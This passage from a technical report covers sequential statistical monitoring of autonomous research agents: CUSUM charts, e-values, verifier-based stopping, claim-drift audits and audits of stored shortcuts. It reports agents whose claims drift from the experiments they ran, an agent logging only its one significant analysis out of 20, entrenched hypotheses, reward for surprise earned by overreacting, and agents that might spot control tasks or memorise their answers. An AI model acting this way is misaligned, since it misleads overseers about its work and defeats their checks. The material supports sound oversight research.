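The charts are most useful together. If calibration fails while the agent's revisions still match its evidence, the company should check whether the world has changed or the likelihoods are out of date. If the revisions no longer match the evidence, it should examine the agent itself. None of the charts would have detected the 12 misplaced orders, which only an audit of the evidence could reveal.

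### Charts on existing registries

To show that a CUSUM on a claim registry works, somebody would have to replay a registry with a known change, such as a new model version, and report the detection delay and the number of false alarms. Of the registry experiments described so far, Takagi's comes closest, but it scored the claims only once, at the end. The averaged forecasts of the five model instances had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Takagi calls them slightly underconfident because seven of the eight claims given between 60% and 80% counted as true. The forecasts for those eight claims averaged 65.5%. If they were calibrated, seven or more of the claims would still count as true about 18% of the time, so the sample is too small to establish miscalibration, let alone a change in it.

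The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol records the histories needed to chart excess movement, but it can't supply outcomes for a calibration test because its verdicts follow from the agent's own probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that every hypothesis starting above 0.7 ended as supported, a worrying result that can be examined using the martingale property. Suppose such hypotheses start at 0.81 and end at either 0.95 or 0.15. For the average to stay at 0.81, about one in six has to end low. With ten hypotheses, a coherent agent would see none end low about 15% of the time, so it is reasonable to suspect entrenchment, but a few runs can't confirm it.

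Tattva AI advertises a Bayesian CUSUM over research claims. A buyer should treat the advertisement as unsupported unless the company provides measured detection delays and false-alarm rates, and should ask how the system handles research claims that share evidence or resolve late.

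## Sequential monitoring of autonomous research agents

A claim registry contains a research agent's conclusions, but the agent does most of its work before it records a claim. The delivery company's agent may write hundreds of reasoning steps and run a dozen queries before it proposes a claim such as C-031. A company that monitors only resolved claims may take months to detect a fault that was already affecting those steps.

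### Steps, experiments and claims

The agent produces observations at three time scales, and each needs its own monitored score and its own source of correct answers.

| Time scale | What a detector can monitor | Change that matters | Possible ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps within a task | A second model's score for each step; the spread of the agent's provisional answers | The run has gone wrong, or the agent has settled on an answer | Tasks with known answers |
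| Experiments within a project | Test results; revisions of probabilities; checks that the code matches the stated method | The experiments no longer test what the agent says they test | A rerun by somebody else, on new data |
| Claims across projects | Outcomes compared with stated probabilities; audits; failures of stored methods | The agent has become less reliable | Replication, resolution rules, blind review by experts |

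An agent might produce 10,000 steps, 50 experiments and five claims in a week. Monitoring the steps therefore gives the quickest alarms, but a strange step often does no harm, while a claim that fails replication is what the company wants to prevent.

### How agents treat evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of research agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, follow a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution, require the agent to form hypotheses and choose tests. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all now old models.

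To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers analysed 626 traces, each the written record of a single run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers defined good and bad habits as patterns in these links and counted the traces that contained each pattern.

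| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis revised in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

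The 68% is the share of traces that contain at least one unused result, so it depends on how many results each run produces. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results, a run with five results has a 23% chance of containing an unused one, and a run with 20 results has a 64% chance. Some unused results are harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and tended to make more tool calls, which may partly explain why it had the highest rate of such traces. The rate was 82% on tasks with a known procedure and 60% on those that required hypotheses.

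The runs behind the 26% include some in which no evidence contradicted a hypothesis, so the figure doesn't mean that agents kept a refuted hypothesis three times out of four. A more direct measure is the share of traces with a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 traces and agreed with the annotating model 95.7% of the time. But evidence counts as ignored when it has no link to a later step, so it would be wrongly counted as ignored if the model missed that link. Reviewing the links the model found would not reveal this mistake.

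Even if the true rates are somewhat lower, they pose a problem for change detection. Ríos-García and colleagues found much the same habits in every group of tasks and on larger problems. As with conversations that decline from the start, a baseline would include these habits, so the company needs an ordinary evaluation to find them. A chart can then show whether they get worse.

The company should also set a new baseline whenever it changes the model. In the paper's statistical analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two kinds of software around the model accounted for 1.5%. But two kinds are a small sample, and Claude Code's decline in 2026 came entirely from the software around the model.

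### Whether the claims match the work

An agent can reason well and still report something other than what it tested. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this *claim drift*, an unresolved mismatch between a claim the agent presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. An agent can change its plan without claim drift if it updates the description and conclusion to match.

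In one project, an agent was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The agent's first version replaced the model instead and performed worse. If the agent had reported that result as a test of the corrections, the claim would have drifted from what the experiment tested, even if every number was right.

The audit covered XCIENTIST, the research system that Wang and colleagues built, and three other systems that had worked on the same three computing problems. A language model extracted the main claims and checked up to three things about each: whether the cited sources support the idea, whether the code that ran matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, later re-examined every check that had ended without a verdict. The table combines the counts from both stages.

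| System | Checks | Mismatches found at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after the second search | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 | 4 (1.1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 | 9 (8.1%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 | 16 (14.4%) | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 | 23 (18.9%) | 7 |

The paper's main measure combines mismatches with unverifiable claims, and by that measure XCIENTIST did better in all nine comparisons. At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches, so most of the difference came from missing records. The second search makes the comparison more convincing because it found real mismatches behind many of those missing records. However, the builders of one system designed the audit, and the systems kept different records. People who reviewed 20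 selected checks changed six verdicts, all to "supported".

A company that charts audit results should chart mismatches and unverifiable claims separately. If an update stops the agent from saving its run logs, the combined rate will jump even though the research is as good as before. The company would want to know about the lost logs, but it would look for the cause in the research.

A stricter research process doesn't remove the need for an outside audit. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that links each hypothesis to its experiments, findings and claims. The agent releases a paper only after every claim it keeps has a complete chain of evidence that passed the system's own inspection. In the evaluation, 37.85% of its claims were supported, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Some of the shortfall from 100% may come from differences between the inspection's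 and the evaluation's standards of support, but an agent's own approval is a poor substitute for ground truth. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent certifies its own evidence, has the same weakness.

### Stopping a run that is going to fail

The company may want to stop an agent partway through a task if it is heading for a wrong answer. A second model, the *verifier*, can score every step, but a low score alone doesn't give the probability of a false alarm. E-valuator, the method that needed at least 59 successful tasks for calibration, turns the scores into a sequential test.

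The test compares two explanations for the scores so far: that they come from a run that will succeed, or from one that will fail. Its statistic after step *t* is

*M*ₜ = P(scores so far | failure) / P(scores so far | success).

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, they fit a simple model that predicts success from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule, *M*ₜ is the predicted odds of failure multiplied by the overall odds of success. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and after three steps the model predicts a 20% chance of success. The predicted odds of failure are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the overall odds of success are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so *M*₃ is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

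If the ratio were exact, stopping when *M* reaches 20 would cause false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the method instead records the peak value of *M* in each of a separate set of successful calibration runs and picks a threshold that few of those peaks exceed. With 100 calibration runs, using the second-highest peak as the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. Scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, but new runs must resemble the calibration runs, so a new agent version needs a new calibration.

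On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but ended 60% of the successful ones.

E-valuator's savings in computation are less impressive. On a set of mathematics problems, it kept 86% of the correct answers while using 84% of the computation. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%. On another dataset, it kept up to 90% of the correct answers while using 80% of the computation. All the tests used mathematics or question answering, so nobody knows how well verifiers can tell a promising research project from one that will fail.

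E-valuator also differs from the detectors in earlier sections because it tests whether the current run will fail, which can happen even when the agent is working normally. To detect a change in the agent, the company could chart the share of runs that E-valuator stops, though a rise could also come from the verifier or harder tasks.

### CUSUM on a model's uncertainty

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a CUSUM to detect when a model's answers become more likely to be right. After each reasoning step, they ask the model for a provisional answer and measure its *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and low when it strongly favours one. In the models they studied, entropy stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. Provisional answers were right less than 20% of the time before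 the drop and more than 60% of the time after it.

The CUSUM adds up the evidence that entropy has dropped, and its alarm stops the model's reasoning. Across three models and several sets of hard questions, this cut the number of words generated by 11.1%. Average accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 59.8% and 58.7% for two competing stopping rules. Entropy dropped about a third of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and a little past the middle on hard ones, so stopping at the drop cuts less of the reasoning on hard problems.

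A false alarm here means stopping while the model is still undecided. The formula for how often this happens assumes independent observations, but successive reasoning steps share most of their context. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that a CUSUM can still detect a shift in dependent data, but the theorem doesn't show that a threshold of ln γ still gives an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. A correct alarm also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can settle firmly on a wrong one.

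*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, by Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), instead describes a monitor that detects trouble by combining signs of uncertainty and repetition in overlapping stretches of 64 tokens. When the running total reaches a threshold, the program deletes the recent text and the model generates it again with slightly different settings. The paper calls the method "CUSUM-shaped" because it doesn't prove that the average bet is fair when nothing is wrong. The threshold came from a trial in which 3 of 62 healthy runs raised an alarm, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 13%.

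On 500 mathematics problems, each tried three times, the method raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4%. On a harder set, where the monitor intervened much less often, accuracy stayed at about 16.6%. In a smaller comparison, removing the reset to zero left accuracy unchanged at 56.2%, so the reset, which was borrowed from Page, may not have contributed anything. A majority vote over five complete attempts reached 70% but used nearly five times the computation.

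| Method | What an alarm means | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | The run will probably fail | Guaranteed if new runs resemble the calibration runs |
| CUSUM on entropy (Xu and colleagues) | The model has settled on an answer | Proved only for independent steps |
| CUSUM-shaped monitor (Ettifouri and colleagues) | The text looks unusual | No guarantee; about 5% in a small trial |

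A heuristic may be good enough if a false alarm only results in a few extra words, but a company that discards whole experiments after an alarm has more reason to insist on a guarantee.

### Several experiments on one hypothesis

An agent often runs several experiments on the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false and the agent keeps testing until one p-value falls below 0.05, it has a 40% chance of a false success within ten tests. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply e-values to this problem in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, where an agent repeatedly tries to refute a hypothesis.

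An *e-value* is the single-experiment counterpart of an e-process. One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

*e* = 1/(2√*p*).

The agent derives something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, tests it against the possibility of no effect, converts the p-value to an e-value, and multiplies that into a running product. P-values of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.01 give e-values of 2.5, 1.8 and 5, with a product of about 22. If the hypothesis is false, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the agent can stop there and count the hypothesis as supported. It may use each result to choose the next experiment, but each p-value has to be valid given all the earlier results, so it can't test the same 400 orders twice.

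Each test also has to bear on the hypothesis. Suppose the agent believes that an update has made predictions worse for business customers, and tests whether the error rate for those customers has risen. If a storm caused the rise, a statistically sound test could still give the agent strong evidence for the wrong explanation.

The 5% limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so an agent that tests 100 false hypotheses may support five of them. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values instead limits the expected share of false discoveries. With 100 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, the agent can accept ten if each has an e-value of at least 100.

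None of this tests whether the agent has become less reliable. A good agent will propose many false hypotheses and reject them, so a run of rejections may only mean that the questions are hard. To measure reliability, the company has to replicate claims that the agent has accepted. If the share of these claims that fail replication rises from 10% to 20%, the calculation is the same as for the deliveries, and the first-order delay at γ = 1,000 is 156 replications, or about 31 months at five replications a month. The calibration charts described earlier can detect some faults sooner because they also use the agent's stated probabilities.

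### Rewarding an agent for surprise

The company also has to consider what the agent is rewarded for. AutoDiscovery, which searches a dataset for hypotheses worth testing, uses belief shift as a reward. A language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after receiving the experimental result, and the search favours hypotheses whose two ratings differ widely.

This reward is useful for finding surprising results, but an agent that overreacts to evidence gets more of it. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50% and the result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A coherent agent moves to 75%, a shift of 25 points, while one that counts the result twice moves to 90%, a shift of 40 points. Selecting claims for large shifts also makes their excess movement look abnormal even when the agent is sound, so the company should chart every hypothesis the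 system tested.

Another problem arises if the model's prior beliefs about new hypotheses ignore earlier discoveries, because the system can then earn the reward again by slightly rewording something it already knows. Later work updates the prior beliefs as results accumulate. A hypothesis that would have started at 30% might then start at 80%, leaving little surprise to reward. The average shift in belief should therefore fall as the system learns, and a company that charts it should not treat the fall as a fault.

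### How long to audit a stored shortcut

Agents that work for months save methods and answers for reuse. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies stored shortcuts that replace several steps of reasoning with one. A shortcut saves time, but it keeps giving the old answer after the facts it depends on change.

Before trusting a shortcut, the system can run it alongside the full reasoning and check its answers. Suppose a good shortcut is right a fraction *r*₁ of the time and an unacceptable one a fraction *r*₀, and the company allows a probability δ of trusting a bad one. The number of audited uses needed is about

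ln(1/δ) / KL(*r*₁, *r*₀),

where KL is the average evidence per use that the shortcut is good. For 90% against 80% and δ = 5%, KL is 0.037 and the answer is about 82 uses. For 95% against 75%, it is only 21. If the company audits one use in ten, the same 82 audits take 820 uses.

The facts may change again before the audits are complete. Suppose the facts behind each shortcut change once in 10,000 queries on average, and the company audits every use. A shortcut that applies to 5% of queries completes its 82 audits after about 1,630 queries, and can then be trusted for about 85% of its uses in the long run. One that applies to 0.5% of queries needs ten times as many queries and can be trusted for only about 20% of its uses. If the company audits only one use in ten, the common shortcut can also be trusted for only 20% of its uses, and the rare one almost never. Zhou and colleagues prove that,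 in the worst case and for very small δ, no safe rule that learns only from audited answers can do better.

Many existing systems count successes and failures. The paper shows that a counter that weights both equally and caps the credit a shortcut can build up is a CUSUM designed for the wrong change. If a healthy shortcut fails 5% of the time, the counter is tuned to detect a rise to 95%. When the failure rate rises to 25%, successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the counter still moves toward trusting the shortcut. The correct weights count each failure about as heavily as seven successes. At a false-alarm rate of one in 160,000 uses, a CUSUM with these weights detects the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as one with equal weights.

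Counters without a limit on credit do worse. In a test with questions about facts that the researchers had edited, counters modelled on two existing systems, ExpeL and ACE, left about half of 156 outdated shortcuts in use at the end, while the CUSUM with correct weights left 2%. The test simplified the original systems by giving every checked answer one vote. It also relied on a program that could check each answer exactly, which a research agent often lacks. For example, a person may need to check a stored rule such as "orders with two tracking numbers are duplicates".

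### Short runs and few independent outcomes

A task may end before a detector has enough evidence. Suppose a run has 12 steps, and each step after the run goes wrong adds an average of 0.3 to the log-likelihood ratio. A test that assumes the run was bad from the start needs a total of 3.0 for a 5% false-alarm limit, which takes about ten steps. A CUSUM that allows the problem to start at any step needs a threshold of 5.5 to guarantee the same limit over 12 steps, which takes about 18 steps. The CUSUM will usually miss a run that goes wrong halfway.

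The company can still detect a lasting fault in the agent by carrying the total over from one run to the next, but the alarm comes too late for the runs that supplied the evidence. For single runs, the company needs a more informative score or a final check before it uses the result.

Monitoring across projects is difficult because many outcomes share a cause. For example, one mistake in the code can affect every claim that relies on it. Suppose the rate of mismatched claims rises from 1% to 5%. A CUSUM needs about 167 independent checks to detect this at γ = 1,000. XCIENTIST's three projects supplied about 120 checks each, so about a project and a half would be enough if the checks were independent. If two checks from the same project had a correlation of only 0.1, the three projects' 362 checks would be worth about 28 independent ones, and detection would take roughly 18 projects. Auditors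 would therefore use their time better by checking a few claims from each of many projects than by checking all the claims from one.

### When the agent chooses its own experiments

A research agent can change its success rate just by changing its mix of work, as the delivery company did when it expanded abroad. An agent that takes on more ambitious questions will look worse, and one that is getting worse can keep its success rate steady by choosing easier work. A rolling baseline would adapt to a new mix, but it could also adapt to a slow decline and so miss it, as in the simulation of learning agents by Helm and colleagues.

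The company can choose some of the agent's tasks itself by mixing in controls, which are tasks with known answers. If an agent runs 50 experiments a week and one in ten is a control, a rise in its failure rate from 10% to 40% takes about 22 controls to detect, or four to five weeks. The controls should resemble the agent's ordinary work as closely as possible, because an agent that recognises them may treat them differently. The company should also replace them regularly, or the agent may store the answers.

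The risk of accepting a bad shortcut also grows with the number of candidates tested. If an agent proposes 20 bad shortcuts and each has an independent 5% chance of passing its audit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the total risk over the whole period between two changes in the facts, however many candidates the agent tries. The company could do the same for an agent that can propose a new hypothesis whenever the last one fails.

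### What a record cannot certify

Better statistics can't help if the record omits a fact the monitor needs. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider two runs that leave identical records, although the agent kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't solve this problem.

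Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a paper. A complete entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a search outside the paper can show whether it does. They cite an estimate that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that does not exist.

The argument applies to statistical detectors too. If two runs have identical records, a detector raises an alarm on both with the same probability, so it can't detect the bad run without raising a false alarm equally often on the good one. Suppose the delivery company's agent tries 20 ways of filtering the orders and logs only the one that gives a significant result. If the 20 analyses are independent, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance 64% of the time. A hash-chained registry would show that nobody altered the entry later, but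 it would not contain the other 19 attempts. The company could get the missing information from the database server's query log, provided the agent can't edit that log.

How often to check the work against outside information depends on how quickly errors build up. If each unit of work is correct with probability *p*, given that the earlier ones were, a stretch of *L* units is free of errors with probability *p*ᴸ. When *p* = 0.95, this probability stays above one half for stretches of up to 13 units. In the paper's example, a task of 100 units has eight checks. If each check finds and corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the chance that at least one leaves an error behind is about 3.8%.

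In the same model, a single check at the end would leave an error only about 1% of the time, because it has just one chance to fail. That figure holds only if one check can repair 100 units of work as reliably as 13. A final check also comes too late if the agent has already deleted data or sent out a false result. Intermediate checks are meant to limit such damage.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. If *p* falls to 0.90, the longest acceptable stretch shrinks from 13 units to six. The company can monitor for this by recording whether each stretch reaches its check without an error and running a CUSUM on the results. With checks still 13 units apart, the share of error-free stretches would fall from 51% to 25%, and the CUSUM would detect the change after about 49 checks at γ = 1,000. By then the agent would have completed more than 600 units of work with checks spaced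 too far apart.
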